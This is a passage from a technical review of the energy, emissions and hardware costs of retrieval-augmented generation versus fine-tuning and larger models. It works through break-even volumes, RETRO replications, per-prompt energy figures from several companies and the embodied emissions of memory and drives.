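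The 68-joule figure is uncertain. It comes from short answers on A100 GPUs with fairly inefficient software, and it excludes the energy used by the rest of the server. Delavande and colleagues' formula for an H100 implies that 1,000 tokens of passages add at least 240 joules to a 200-token answer, which would cut every break-even volume in the tables by more than two thirds. On a well-run server with large batches, the passages could add much less than 68 joules, which would raise the break-even volumes.

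A fine-tuned model may also need its own GPU, while a RAG system can share a general model with other services. In *LLM-PowerTrace*, an A100 with a model loaded drew 73 watts while waiting for its first request. Over a day, that is 1.75 kilowatt-hours, as much energy as retrieval adds over 93,000 questions. For a service with few requests, this idle consumption could matter more than the energy used for fine-tuning.

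*Green AI for Sustainable Question Answering*, a 2026 preprint, compares the emissions of RAG, full fine-tuning and LoRA, and proposes a break-even analysis across query volumes and update frequencies. Its abstract gives no break-even volume, but reports that LoRA had the lowest emissions of the fine-tuning methods for both models tested. These were T5-small and DistilBERT, which are tiny by current standards. The questions came from SQuAD, where a model normally receives the passage that contains the answer, so fine-tuning mainly teaches it to find answers in a text rather than to remember facts.

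### Fine-tuning changes the energy per answer

The break-even calculation above assumes that a fine-tuned model uses as much energy per answer as the original. Two studies give reasons to doubt this, one suggesting that it uses more and the other that it uses less.

In *Tug of Watts*, Sudhi, Billi and colleagues (2026) ran 13 models on the same medical questions before and after LoRA fine-tuning. Twelve used more energy afterwards, and the median increase was 57%. Llama-3.1-8B's energy use for the whole test rose from 0.038 to 0.060 kilowatt-hours, while its accuracy improved only from 69.6% to 70.7%. Qwen3-14B used only 16% more energy, and its accuracy improved from 74.7% to 81.0%.

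The study doesn't explain the increase. One possible cause is that the software kept the adapters separate from the main weights, which adds two small matrix multiplications at each adapter. These need little arithmetic but take time to start. Merging the adapters into the weights would remove the extra multiplications. The measurements are also rough, since the researchers estimated CPU and memory power and took readings only every 15 seconds.

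If the energy of an answer without retrieval really rises from 41 to 64 joules, retrieval's extra energy would fall from 68 to 45 joules, and the break-even volume would rise by about half.

The other study found that fine-tuned models write much shorter answers. *Assessment of RAG and Fine-Tuning for Industrial Question-Answering-Applications* (Sturm, Pichlmeier and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on private BMW data, including 2,168 sections of car manuals averaging 107 tokens each. GPT-4o wrote the questions and reference answers. Llama-3.2-3B's answers averaged 207 tokens without adaptation, 51 with RAG and 20 after fine-tuning. The reference answers averaged 15 tokens, so the fine-tuned model had probably learned their style.

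Sturm and colleagues did not measure energy. The last column of this table applies Delavande and colleagues' figures for Llama-3.1-8B on an H100, 0.22 joules per prompt token and 7.7 per written token, to the lengths in the BMW tests:

| System | Prompt tokens | Answer tokens | Estimated energy (J) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted model | 319 | 207 | 1,660 |
| RAG with five passages | 904 | 51 | 590 |
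| Fine-tuned model | 319 | 20 | 220 |
| Fine-tuned model with RAG | 904 | 22 | 370 |

By this estimate, RAG uses less energy than the unadapted model, because the shorter answers save far more energy than the retrieved passages add. In *RAGMark*, by contrast, passages probably made the answers longer. The fine-tuned model uses about 370 joules less than RAG, and nearly two thirds of that difference comes from generating fewer tokens. The differences would be smaller on a busy server, where large batches greatly reduce the energy needed to generate each token.

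Prompting can also produce short answers. The prompts in the BMW tests set no limit on length, so adding a sentence asking for brief answers might have saved much of this energy with almost no extra computation.

### Whether fine-tuning teaches the facts

A break-even volume is of little use if one system gives worse answers. The Law-MT results are encouraging for fine-tuning, but they measure perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting the vocabulary and set phrases of legal writing. A model can predict these well without knowing what a particular regulation requires.

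Question-answering tests mostly favour retrieval. According to Sturm and colleagues' review of earlier work, Ovadia and co-authors found in 2023 that RAG consistently did better than further training on plain text, both for facts that were probably in the model's original training data and for new ones. In 2024, Soudani and co-authors found that fine-tuning helped but RAG did much better, especially on little-known subjects. By October 2026, *How To Train Your World Model* (2026) described "widespread agreement" that RAG is the more effective way to acquire knowledge, though neither method is better at everything.

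More recently, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) evaluated two kinds of fine-tuning separately in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*. They collected Wikipedia text about events in 2024, which the models' original training data didn't cover, and tested three 7-billion-parameter models on multiple-choice questions that required combining several facts. Each question had four options, so random guessing would score 25%.

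| Method | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-7B, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 27.6% | 27.8% | 32.6% |
| Further training on the text | 32.0% | 32.9% | 39.2% |
| RAG | 65.4% | 67.2% | 75.3% |
| Training on questions and answers | 81.3% | 83.2% | 88.4% |

Twenty passes of further training on the text raised accuracy by only 4 to 7 points. By the 4N rule for LoRA, that takes about 1,600 times as many FLOPs as embedding the text once with a 177-million-parameter encoder. The gain was probably small because predicting the next word of an article is a different task from answering a question about it. The training was also fairly weak, with small adapters on only some of the attention weights, so stronger training might have done better.

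Training on questions and answers scored highest, but the comparison favours it. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the training questions and GPT-4 wrote the test questions from the same short passages, so training covered much of what the test asked about. The fine-tuned models also had an output layer for choosing among the options. The RAG system used models with no training for the task, and two of the three had never been trained to follow instructions. Some of the gap probably comes from the fine-tuned models learning the format rather than the facts. Yang and colleagues did not test a fine-tuned model with retrieval.

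In the BMW tests, the models also trained on thousands of questions about the same documents, but they had to write answers in their own words, and RAG consistently gave more correct answers than fine-tuning. Sturm and colleagues note that an earlier study of commercial fine-tuning services had likewise found that the models struggled with questions that went beyond their training examples.

### The cost of wrong answers

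Sturm and colleagues included answer quality in their costs. If one attempt costs $G$ and succeeds with probability $S$, and a user repeats it until it succeeds, the expected cost is $G/S$. They added 10 cents for a person to check each answer and one dollar for a person to find the answer when the user gives up on the system. RAG cost the most per request but the least overall, because it required less human work. On a harder set of quality reports full of codes and abbreviations, using an unadapted model cost up to $1.43 per question, more than having a person do all the work.

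These results are in dollars, and prices are a poor guide to energy use. GPT-4o's input tokens cost a quarter as much as its output tokens, while a prompt token in the H100 tests used about a thirty-fifth as much energy as a generated token. Prices therefore overstate the energy needed to read passages relative to generating text. GPT-4o also both wrote the questions and judged the answers. The data are private, so other researchers cannot repeat the test.

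The same reasoning applies to energy. Suppose retrieval adds 68 joules per question and raises accuracy from 32.0% to 65.4%, which are Mistral-7B's scores with further training on the text and with retrieval. Retrieval then prevents about one wrong answer in every three questions and uses about 204 joules to do so. A laptop drawing 30 watts uses that much in seven seconds. If a wrong answer makes the user search for even a minute, retrieval saves energy at any volume, so there is no break-even point. The figures come from different models and tests, but the margin is wide.

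Where fine-tuning gives equally good answers, as it may for a fixed set of common questions, the original formula applies.

### Side effects, and using both

Fine-tuning can also damage what a model already knows. LoRA trains few weights, but they alter the output of every weight matrix they are attached to. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) argues that LoRA is just as prone to overwriting knowledge as full fine-tuning. If the adapter hasn't been merged into the original weights, an operator can remove it to restore the original model.

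The choice of training text also affects a model's other skills. Lambert and Luccioni's 7-billion-parameter model scored 69 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, after training on the original answers in their datasets, but 55 after training on answers written by the larger model. The larger model's answers led to slightly better results in mathematics (77 against 74). A test limited to the new domain would miss such a loss of general knowledge. RAG doesn't change the weights, so the model keeps its other skills.

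Many operators can combine fine-tuning with a datastore. Fine-tuning can teach a model the style, format and vocabulary of a domain while the datastore supplies the facts, so the operator doesn't have to fine-tune again each time the facts change. In a 2024 study of agricultural questions that Sturm and colleagues cite, the combination gave the best results. In their own tests on car manuals, adding fine-tuning to RAG made no detectable difference to the two Llama models' accuracy, but it cut the smaller model's answers from 51 to 22 tokens. By the estimate above, that would save about 220 joules per question, so the savings would equal the energy used by a 2.4-kilowatt-hour fine-tuning job after about 39,000 questions.

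A RAG system also has two models to tune, the encoder and the language model. *A Comparison of Independent and Joint Fine-tuning Strategies for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Lawton, Samuel and colleagues, 2025) compared tuning them separately, together and in two phases. All three strategies improved the answers by about the same amount, but they needed significantly different amounts of computation. Which suitable strategy needs the least depends partly on whether the training data identify the correct passage for each question. It also depends on whether the operator has to search for good training settings for both models, since every trial is another fine-tuning run.

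## Replacing a larger model with a smaller one that retrieves

Retrieval nearly always increases the energy a given model uses per answer. It can still save energy overall if a small model with retrieval answers as well as a large model without it. The small model uses less energy for each token it reads or writes, and this saving may exceed the energy spent on searching and on reading the retrieved passages. The length of the answer, the load on the server and the size of the datastore determine whether it does. Whether the small model can match the large one's answers depends mostly on the task.

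### When a smaller model saves energy

Suppose a question has $I$ tokens, the answer $O$ and the retrieved passages $P$. The small model uses $a_S$ joules to read a token and $b_S$ to write one, and the large model uses $a_L$ and $b_L$. If only the small model retrieves, and it searches once, it uses less energy when

$$E_{\text{search}} + P a_S < I(a_L - a_S) + O(b_L - b_S)$$

The left side is the energy that retrieval adds, and the right side is the energy that the smaller model saves on the question and the answer. The inequality omits the energy used to reread the passages from the KV cache, which would increase the left side, especially in large batches. If the model searches every few tokens instead of once, it uses the energy on the left side again for each search.

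The condition is simpler for arithmetic, because the 2N rule applies to reading and writing alike. Ignoring the search, the small model needs fewer FLOPs when

$$P < \left(\frac{N_L}{N_S} - 1\right)(I + O)$$

An 8-billion-parameter model with retrieval uses less computation than a 70-billion-parameter model without it as long as the retrieved passages are less than 7.75 times the combined length of the question and answer. For a 100-token question and a 200-token answer, the limit is about 2,300 tokens of passages. With a 10-token answer, it falls to about 850, so 1,000 tokens of passages would cancel the saving.

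In Kim and colleagues' measurements of chat replies, the 70-billion-parameter model used eight times as much GPU energy as the 8-billion-parameter one. The energy figures in the table are based on the assumption that this ratio holds for both reading and writing. They are for a 100-token question with 1,000 tokens of passages. The rows for single requests use Delavande and colleagues' figures for Llama-3.1-8B on an H100, and the rows for large batches use Fortuna and colleagues' figures for Qwen2.5-7B on an A100.

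| Server load | Answer tokens | Reading the passages (J) | Saved by the smaller model (J) | Left for the search (J) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One request at a time | 10 | 220 | 693 | 473 |
| One request at a time | 200 | 220 | 10,934 | 10,714 |
| 256 requests in a batch | 10 | 25 | 20 | −5 |
| 256 requests in a batch | 200 | 25 | 63 | 38 |

In the *Hermes* tests, searching 100 billion tokens took about 35 joules of CPU energy. With one request at a time, the small model would save energy even after such a search. On the busy server, it would save almost nothing with long answers and use more energy than the larger one with short answers, because most of its savings come from generating text, and batching makes that take little energy per answer.

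A small model also needs less memory. At two bytes per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 gigabytes and needs at least two 80-gigabyte GPUs, while an 8-billion-parameter model fits on one. For a service that gets few requests, the idle power of the extra GPU could matter more than anything in the table.

### RETRO and its replications

The best-known early case for this substitution is DeepMind's RETRO, which Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021) described in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*. After each 64-token chunk of text, RETRO embeds the chunk with BERT, a small older language model, and searches the datastore for similar chunks. Each result contains a matching chunk and the 64 tokens that followed it in the source, which may resemble what comes next in the new text.

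RETRO processes retrieved passages with a two-layer encoder of about 19 million parameters instead of putting them in the prompt. Every third layer of the main model, starting with the sixth, has an extra attention step that uses the encoder's output. Encoding two 128-token passages takes about 10 billion FLOPs, compared with about 900 billion for a 7-billion-parameter model to process one 64-token chunk. The KV cache stays valid when new passages arrive, so the model avoids the repeated processing that makes short strides compute-intensive in In-Context RALM.

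The datastore held 1.75 trillion tokens in the tests. A search took 10 milliseconds, or 0.16 milliseconds per token in the chunk. The index took up 93 terabytes. Keeping it in main memory would draw about 14 kilowatts at 0.15 watts per gigabyte, although compression would greatly reduce this.

RETRO, with 7.5 billion parameters, predicted text from a varied collection called the Pile about as well as GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, which have some 25 times as many parameters. Results differed by subject, and RETRO did no better than an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and chat logs about the Ubuntu operating system. On a web text collection, the gain from retrieval was comparable to a tenfold increase in parameters.

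Some of the gain came from test text that was also in the datastore. On WikiText-103, perplexity was 22.96 without retrieval, 18.97 with a datastore of Wikipedia, and 3.92 with the full datastore. Borgeaud and colleagues attribute the last drop partly to copies of test passages that their filters missed.

In *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers*, Norlund, Doostmohammadi and colleagues (2023) rebuilt a small RETRO model and checked which tokens benefited from retrieval. Retrieval lowered prediction error by 11% overall, by 42% on computer code and by only 3% on Wikipedia. Nearly all of the improvement came from tokens that also appeared in the retrieved passages. For other tokens, retrieval made predictions slightly worse on balance. Copying helps when the answer is in a passage, but it can't replace the other abilities of a larger model. The replication used about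 2.5% as much data as the original, so larger RETRO models may do more than copy.

At NVIDIA, Wang, Ping and colleagues (2023), in *Shall We Pretrain Autoregressive Language Models with Retrieval?*, trained RETRO and ordinary models of matching sizes on the same text. They measured perplexity and average accuracy on nine language tasks, which makes it possible to test the substitution directly:

| Parameters | Perplexity, ordinary | Perplexity, RETRO | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, RETRO |
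|---|---|---|---|---|
| 148 million | 17.76 | 12.99 | 46.7% | 47.4% |
| 410 million | 13.18 | 10.06 | 50.0% | 50.4% |
| 1.5 billion | 10.18 | 8.10 | 54.3% | 55.0% |

The two smaller RETRO models each had slightly better perplexity than an ordinary model about three to four times their size, but were much less accurate. Adding retrieval to the 410-million-parameter model raised accuracy by 0.4 points, while increasing its size to 1.5 billion parameters raised accuracy by 4.3 points. At 9.5 billion parameters, RETRO scored 60.5% and the ordinary model 60.0%. Training with retrieval took about 25% more GPU hours.

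The results were different for factual questions. On Natural Questions, an ordinary model scored 36.1% after fine-tuning, while RETRO++, an improved version of RETRO, scored 54.1%. Standard RAG, in which an ordinary model is fine-tuned to read retrieved passages in its prompt, reached 50.9%, achieving most of the gain without RETRO's special design.

A later model further weakens the case for searching every 64 tokens. Wang, Ping and colleagues (*InstructRetro*, 2023) added RETRO's retrieval to a 43-billion-parameter model for the last 100 billion tokens of training, which increased total GPU hours by 2.58%. After training the model to follow instructions, they removed the retrieval encoder and got comparable results on their tests. The benefit seems to have come from the additional training rather than from the encoder.

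### Saving on training and paying per answer

RETRO's datastore was private. *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore* (Shao, He and colleagues, 2024) introduced a public one, MassiveDS, with 1.4 trillion tokens of web pages, books, scientific papers, code and other text. The system adds the best three 256-word passages to the prompt of an unmodified model.

With this datastore, Llama-2 7B's score rose from 64.1% to 77.0% on TriviaQA and from 26.6% to 34.6% on Natural Questions. Fewer than 100 billion tokens of the datastore were enough for the 7B model to beat Llama-2 13B, which ran without retrieval, on both benchmarks.

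Shao and colleagues also compared models with and without retrieval at equal training computation, counting the embedding of the datastore as part of training. They used saved versions of the Pythia and OLMo models from different points in training, which avoided training every combination from scratch. The models with retrieval did better on both sets of factual questions.

The Llama-2 models show how much training computation retrieval can save. The 7-billion-parameter and 13-billion-parameter models were each trained on about 2 trillion tokens, so by the 6N rule the larger one took 7.2 × 10²² more FLOPs. Embedding all of MassiveDS with a 177-million-parameter encoder takes about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, less than a hundredth of that difference.

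Shao and colleagues left the computation needed to answer questions to future work, and retrieval compares much less favourably on that measure. Three passages add about 1,000 tokens. With a 150-token prompt and a 10-token answer, the 7-billion-parameter model needs about 16 trillion FLOPs with retrieval, and the 13-billion-parameter model needs 4 trillion without it. Excluding the search, the computation saved in training would offset the difference for about 6 billion questions. That saving matters to a company choosing which model to train, but an operator choosing between two existing models saves no training computation, so the smaller model with retrieval uses more in total from the first question.

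The search could add even more energy. If search energy keeps growing in proportion to the datastore's size, as in the *Hermes* tests, each search of 1.4 trillion tokens would take about 490 joules. That would exceed the saving in every case in the earlier comparison of 8- and 70-billion-parameter models, except when generating a 200-token answer with one request at a time. Using a datastore a tenth of the size, or searching only the relevant parts, makes the substitution far more plausible.

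### Dividing a budget between training and retrieval

More recent studies ask how much text to train on and how much to put in the datastore. Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, trained models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens, then gave them datastores of different sizes. In the formula they fitted, retrieval reduces the prediction error on correct answers by

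$$\Delta = \frac{C \log(1 + \eta r)}{n^{\delta}\, t^{\zeta}}$$

Here $r$ is the size of the datastore in billions of tokens, $n$ is the number of parameters in billions, and $t$ is the number of training tokens per parameter, divided by ten. The researchers fitted the constants $C$, $\eta$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ separately for each test. On seven of nine tests, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ were positive, so retrieval reduced error more in smaller models and in models with less training per parameter.

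The benefit grows logarithmically with the size of the datastore, so each added token helps less. A datastore with one token per model parameter achieved a median of 91% of the largest gain. If this held for an 8-billion-parameter model, 8 billion tokens would provide most of the gain, and each search would take only about 3 joules by the *Hermes* figures.

That would remove one of the main obstacles, but the evidence is limited. The datastores were random samples of web text with at most 20 billion tokens, and the fit could not establish how small a datastore can be before retrieval stops helping. Shao and colleagues found that scores on factual questions kept rising as the datastore grew to 1.4 trillion tokens. Rare facts probably explain much of the difference, since a small random sample is unlikely to contain them. Ning, Kong and colleagues (2025) found support for this explanation in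 *Less LLM, More Documents*, where a larger datastore could often match the gain from moving up a model size, mainly because it was more likely to contain a passage with the answer.

Singh and colleagues also estimated that each datastore token typically replaced more than one training token once a model had trained on about five tokens per parameter. This ratio measures how efficiently the system uses text and does not account for computation. Their system retrieved five 900-token passages, enough to fill the 4,096-token context. For the 3-billion-parameter model, processing these passages and embedding the query took about 30 trillion FLOPs. A model of about 120 billion parameters could process the 128-token question alone with the same amount of computation.

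In *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*, Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025) worked at a larger scale and used the same collection of text for training and retrieval. On MMLU, retrieval improved accuracy by the same amount, on average, as training with 4.9 times the computation. The factor ranged from 7.2 for the second-smallest training budget to 2.9 for the largest, where retrieval raised accuracy from 76.3% to 81.9%.

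A 4.9-fold saving in training computation corresponds to only about a 2.2-fold difference in model size, because developers usually divide extra training computation about equally between a larger model and more text. For a 300-token question and answer, the FLOP condition then allows only about 360 tokens of passages, or about 210 at the largest scale, where the saving is 2.9-fold. The limit based on energy could be higher on a lightly loaded server.

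### Measured energy with retrieval at every size

Two studies measured both energy and answer quality, but their large models also used retrieval. The large models therefore needed energy for searching and reading too, which made the comparison much more favorable to the smaller models.

*Towards Automatically Optimizing Retrieval Augmented AI Systems* (2025) tested Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, five encoders and 12 settings for the number of retrieved passages, from 1 to 50. The questions came from FinanceBench, which covers company filings, and FRAMES, where answers require facts from several articles. With a stronger retriever, the smaller model matched the larger one's accuracy and used 5.42 times less energy per question. Energy use differed by a factor of up to 20.2 between some systems whose accuracy was within three percentage points.

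These matches occur partly because the larger model was poorly configured, for example with a weak encoder or too many passages. With an equally good retriever, the 70-billion-parameter model could still be more accurate. The energy figures cover only the GPUs. The 70-billion-parameter model also judged the answers. On FRAMES, every system scored below about 20%, and the choice of language model affected accuracy more than the retriever or the number of passages did.

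Smits and Walkowiak (2026), in *Evaluating Cost-Efficiency of LLMs in a RAG Setup on Polish Wikipedia*, gave each model the same ten retrieved passages for each of 1,000 questions in Polish. GPT-4o compared the answers in pairs, and the researchers turned the results into ratings with an average of 1. They measured energy at the power supply of a server with H100 GPUs while sending 100 questions one at a time.

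| Model | Parameters | Rating | Answer tokens | Energy per question (kJ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLLuM-70 | 70 billion | 1.29 | 255 | 21.6 |
| PLLuM-12 | 12 billion | 1.27 | 235 | 3.5 |
| Bielik-11 | 11 billion | 1.06 | 670 | 10.2 |
| Bielik-4.5 | 4.6 billion | 0.80 | 386 | 4.2 |
| Gemma-3-4 | 4 billion | 0.63 | 173 | 4.3 |

PLLuM-12 nearly matched the 70-billion-parameter PLLuM-70 while using 84% less energy. The still smaller models gave worse answers without saving more energy, because Bielik-4.5 wrote longer answers and Gemma ran inefficiently on the software used. Compressing PLLuM-70's weights to eight bits roughly halved its memory use but raised its energy use to 63 kilojoules per question, because the software had to convert the weights back as it ran.

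The study did not test the models without retrieval, but their energy use without it can be roughly estimated. Smits and Walkowiak put the passages at 2,000 to 4,000 tokens. If a prompt token uses a thirty-fifth as much energy as a generated one, as in the H100 tests, reading 3,000 tokens accounts for about a quarter of PLLuM-70's energy. Without the passages, PLLuM-70 would use about 16 kilojoules for an answer of the same length, still more than four times as much as PLLuM-12 uses with them. PLLuM-12's advantage would be smaller on a server with large batches. The ratings also reflect one language model's preferences on one set of encyclopedia questions, for which the passages usually contain the facts.

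### Which tasks allow the substitution

The substitution works best when a passage states the answer and the model only has to find it. Shao and colleagues found that, on factual questions, retrieval helped Pythia models trained on up to 300 billion tokens about as much as it helped OLMo models trained on up to 2 trillion tokens of better data. The ability to pick out a stated fact seems to develop early in training. On SimpleQA, a set of short questions about obscure facts, Fang and colleagues found that retrieval with a reranker raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 1.5% to 74.0%. Retrieval is essential here, because no plausible saving from using a smaller model would matter if that model got nearly every answer wrong.

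Replacing a larger model with a smaller one that retrieves works much less well when the model has to reason from what it finds. Retrieving from MassiveDS raised Llama-2 7B's score on MMLU only from 45.8% to 49.3%, and on medical exam questions from 36.6% to 39.4%. Retrieval did not let a smaller model beat a larger one on either test. Pythia models scored close to random guessing on both, with or without retrieved passages, even at 12 billion parameters.

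Better retrieval has since improved these results. In tests by Fang and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B rose from 71.6% to 77.7% on MMLU and from 30.6% to 34.8% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Generating several answers per question and taking a vote raised the MMLU score to 82.1%, but each extra answer uses more energy. *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks* (2025) also reports consistent gains on reasoning tests, using a datastore small enough for one server.

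Retrieval can also help large models, so gains for small models are not enough to justify replacing a large one. The single-server datastore helped models of every size tested, from 8 to 70 billion parameters. Singh and colleagues found that retrieval improved accuracy more in larger models on all six multiple-choice tests they analysed, although it usually reduced prediction error more in smaller ones. On such tasks, retrieval may widen the gap between small and large models. For factual questions with a suitable datastore, a small model with retrieval can replace a much larger one and save energy, provided the retrieved passages are short enough that processing them does not cancel the savings.

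## From energy to emissions, water and hardware

Retrieval usually moves energy use from training a model to running it. This changes who uses the energy, when and where, which affects emissions and water use. Large datastores also need memory and storage, and manufacturing this hardware causes emissions before the system is used. Emissions and water use per question are usually tiny, but they add up over billions of questions. The amounts per question can be much larger for a service that keeps a big index running for few users.

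### From training to everyday use

Much of the debate about emissions from language models goes back to Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum's *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019). They ran several models for up to a day each, recorded the power draw, and scaled the results up to the full training time. They estimated that training one translation model with 213 million parameters emitted 87 kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent (CO₂e), a unit that also counts other greenhouse gases. Their estimate for an automated search for a better model design was 284 tonnes, about five times the lifetime emissions of a car, including fuel.

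In *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021) recalculated the second figure. Most of them worked at Google, where the search had taken place, so they knew the actual procedure, hardware and data centre. They got 3.2 tonnes, lower by a factor of 88. They added that the new design had since saved 48 tonnes in training a single chatbot. These models are tiny by current standards, but the correction is still a good example of how wrong an outside estimate can be.

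In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) questioned whether it is fair that climate change threatens people in the Maldives and Sudan while developers build large models for English and not for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic. They also pointed out that running a widely used model may take far more energy than training it. In that case, a model that answers efficiently may be the better choice even if its training takes more energy. This is an argument against retrieval wherever a fine-tuned model gives equally good answers.

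Patterson and colleagues illustrated the same point with an example in which training takes 10% of a model's total energy and use takes 90%. A new model that doubles the training energy but cuts the energy of use by 20% still lowers the total by 8%. Retrieval makes the opposite trade, using less energy in training and more in use. With the same split, halving the training energy saves 5% of the total, and a 5.6% rise in the energy of use cancels that saving.

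Attention has since shifted to everyday use. *Toward Sustainable Generative AI* (Kim, Yoo and Chung, 2025), a review of methods for measuring AI's carbon footprint, cites estimates that running language models may account for more than 90% of their computing. It also notes that companies don't systematically disclose their energy data.

The lack of data is a particular problem for retrieval because its energy use is spread over thousands of operators, and even a single system may use a model from one company and a database hosted by another. A training run, by contrast, has one developer, who can measure its energy once and publish the figure. Guo and colleagues, who tested energy-saving techniques in a working chatbot, found that earlier research on RAG had concentrated on accuracy and speed and largely neglected energy.

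### Converting joules to carbon dioxide

The emissions from running a system are

$$C = E \times \text{PUE} \times I$$

where $E$ is the energy used by the computing equipment, PUE is the data centre's power usage effectiveness, and $I$ is the carbon intensity of the electricity, in grams of CO₂e per kilowatt-hour.

In *RAGMark*, five retrieved passages added 68 joules (0.019 watt-hours) of GPU energy to each question. At 400 grams of CO₂e per kilowatt-hour, that is 7.6 milligrams per question before any overhead. A billion questions would add 19 megawatt-hours and 7.6 tonnes of CO₂e. Patterson and colleagues put one passenger's return flight between San Francisco and New York at 1.2 tonnes, so the total would equal about six such trips.

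The result depends heavily on the assumptions. The table starts from the same 68 joules. The last three rows multiply that figure by 1.8 to cover the whole server, as in the Blackwell measurements by Luo and colleagues, and then add data-centre overhead.

| What the estimate covers | PUE | Carbon intensity (g/kWh) | Per question (mg) | Per billion questions (t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs only | not included | 400 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
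| Server in a Google data centre, counting clean-energy purchases | 1.09 | 94 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| The same server, using the local grid mix | 1.09 | 345 | 13 | 13 |
| Server powered by gas generators on site | 1.45 | 640 | 32 | 32 |

The Google figures come from Elsworth and colleagues, and both describe the same electricity in 2024. The lower, 94 grams, is market-based, which means it credits the company for the clean electricity it buys. The higher, 345 grams, is location-based and reflects the mix of power stations on the grids that supply the data centres. The last row uses the default settings of Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard*, a tool updated in September 2026. Those settings alone make its result nine times the lowest one.

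### Published figures for a single prompt

OpenAI, Google and Mistral have published figures for their own models, while Microsoft has simulated the energy use of large open models from other developers. Elsworth and colleagues list the OpenAI and Mistral figures alongside Google's own:

| Company and subject | Method | Energy (Wh) | CO₂e (g) | Water (mL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, average ChatGPT prompt (June 2025) | Not explained | 0.34 | not given | 0.3 |
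| Google, median Gemini text prompt (May 2025) | Measured across its data centres | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| Mistral, 400-token response (July 2025) | Life-cycle assessment | not given | 1.14 | 45 |
| Microsoft, other developers' open models above 200 billion parameters (2026) | Simulation | 0.31 | not given | 0 to 0.067 |

Of Google's 0.24 watt-hours, the AI chips use 0.14, the CPUs and main memory use 0.06, and idle machines and data-centre overhead use 0.02 each. The electricity accounts for 0.023 grams of CO₂e, and most of the remaining 0.010 grams comes from manufacturing the hardware. Using the location-based carbon intensity would raise the total to about 0.09 grams, three times the published figure.

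The "median" is also calculated in an unusual way. Elsworth and colleagues calculated the average energy per prompt for each model behind Gemini, ranked the models by that average, and reported the average for the model that served the middle prompt. This keeps a few very long prompts from raising the figure, but it also means that multiplying 0.24 watt-hours by the number of prompts would probably understate Google's total. The figure is also old. Energy per prompt had fallen by a factor of 33 in the year before May 2025, and the models and how people use them have changed since.

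The Microsoft estimate comes from Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, published in *Joule* in 2026. They divided the power of a busy server with H100 GPUs by the number of tokens it generates per second, then multiplied by the length of the answer and the data centre's overhead. They repeated this 10,000 times with different plausible values. The median was 0.31 watt-hours per answer, and half the results fell between 0.16 and 0.60. For answers with a median length of 5,000 tokens instead of 300, the energy rose to 3.91 watt-hours.

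Comparisons between energy figures are unreliable, even for the same model, because the figures cover different things. Oviedo and colleagues list measurements of Llama 3.1 70B that range from 0.04 to 1.01 watt-hours per query after adjustment for number precision. The highest came from a test that ran one request at a time, and the lowest came from a test with realistic batching. Most such tests count only GPU energy.

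None of these figures measures retrieval separately. Google's method counts the power used by machines that contain AI chips and excludes data storage, so it would probably leave out a search index on separate servers. Oviedo and colleagues fix the prompt at 500 tokens and scale the energy with the length of the answer. They acknowledge that this handles long prompts poorly and name retrieval as one of the affected uses. In *Energy use of AI inference*, a commentary on their study, Mytton adds that one visible request may involve several model calls, searches and checks. He recommends measuring energy per completed task instead of per prompt.

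Subject to these limits, five passages added 0.019 watt-hours in *RAGMark*, or about 8% of Google's median. That test used a model with 8 billion parameters. A much larger model would use more energy to read the same passages, but a production server would run either model more efficiently than the *RAGMark* software did.

Estimates for other commercial models have to rely on comparison with open models. The CLEER method measures open models on known hardware, matches each closed model to the open ones that perform most like it, and estimates its energy per token from theirs. Its tests covered more than 425 million tokens. The comparison uses the same number of tokens for every model, so a model that tends to write long answers looks more efficient than it is in practice.

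### Emissions from making memory and storage

Embodied emissions are the emissions from making hardware. They matter more for a retrieval-augmented model than for a parametric model of the same size, because the datastore and its index need their own memory or drives.

Estimates for main memory agree fairly well. *Unveiling Environmental Impacts of Large Language Model Serving* (2025) uses 65 grams of CO₂e per gigabyte, and *Cache Your Prompt When It's Green* (2025) gives 30.8 kilograms for 512 gigabytes, or 60 grams per gigabyte. Estimates for solid-state drives vary by a factor of five. The figure in *Cache Your Prompt When It's Green* works out at 30 grams per gigabyte, *Life Cycle Analysis for Emissions of Scientific Computing Centres* (2025) gives 89, and *EcoServe* (2025) gives 110 to 160.

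Applying 65 grams to memory and 30 to 160 grams to drives gives rough figures for the stores in earlier examples:

| Store | Size | Kept in | Embodied emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster index of 100 million passages | 71 GB | Memory | 5 kg |
| Graph index of the same passages | 166 GB | Memory | 11 kg |
| Cluster index of a trillion tokens | about 10 TB | Memory | 650 kg |
| RETRO's index | 93 TB | Drives | 3 to 15 t |
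| Parametric RAG adapters for 100 million passages | 472 TB | Drives | 14 to 76 t |

For an index held in memory, electricity causes far more emissions than manufacturing. The graph index draws about 25 watts continuously, or 219 kilowatt-hours a year, which emits 88 kilograms of CO₂e at 400 grams per kilowatt-hour. Manufacturing the memory adds less than 3 kilograms a year when spread over four years. For drives, which can hold data without power, manufacturing probably causes more emissions than electricity.

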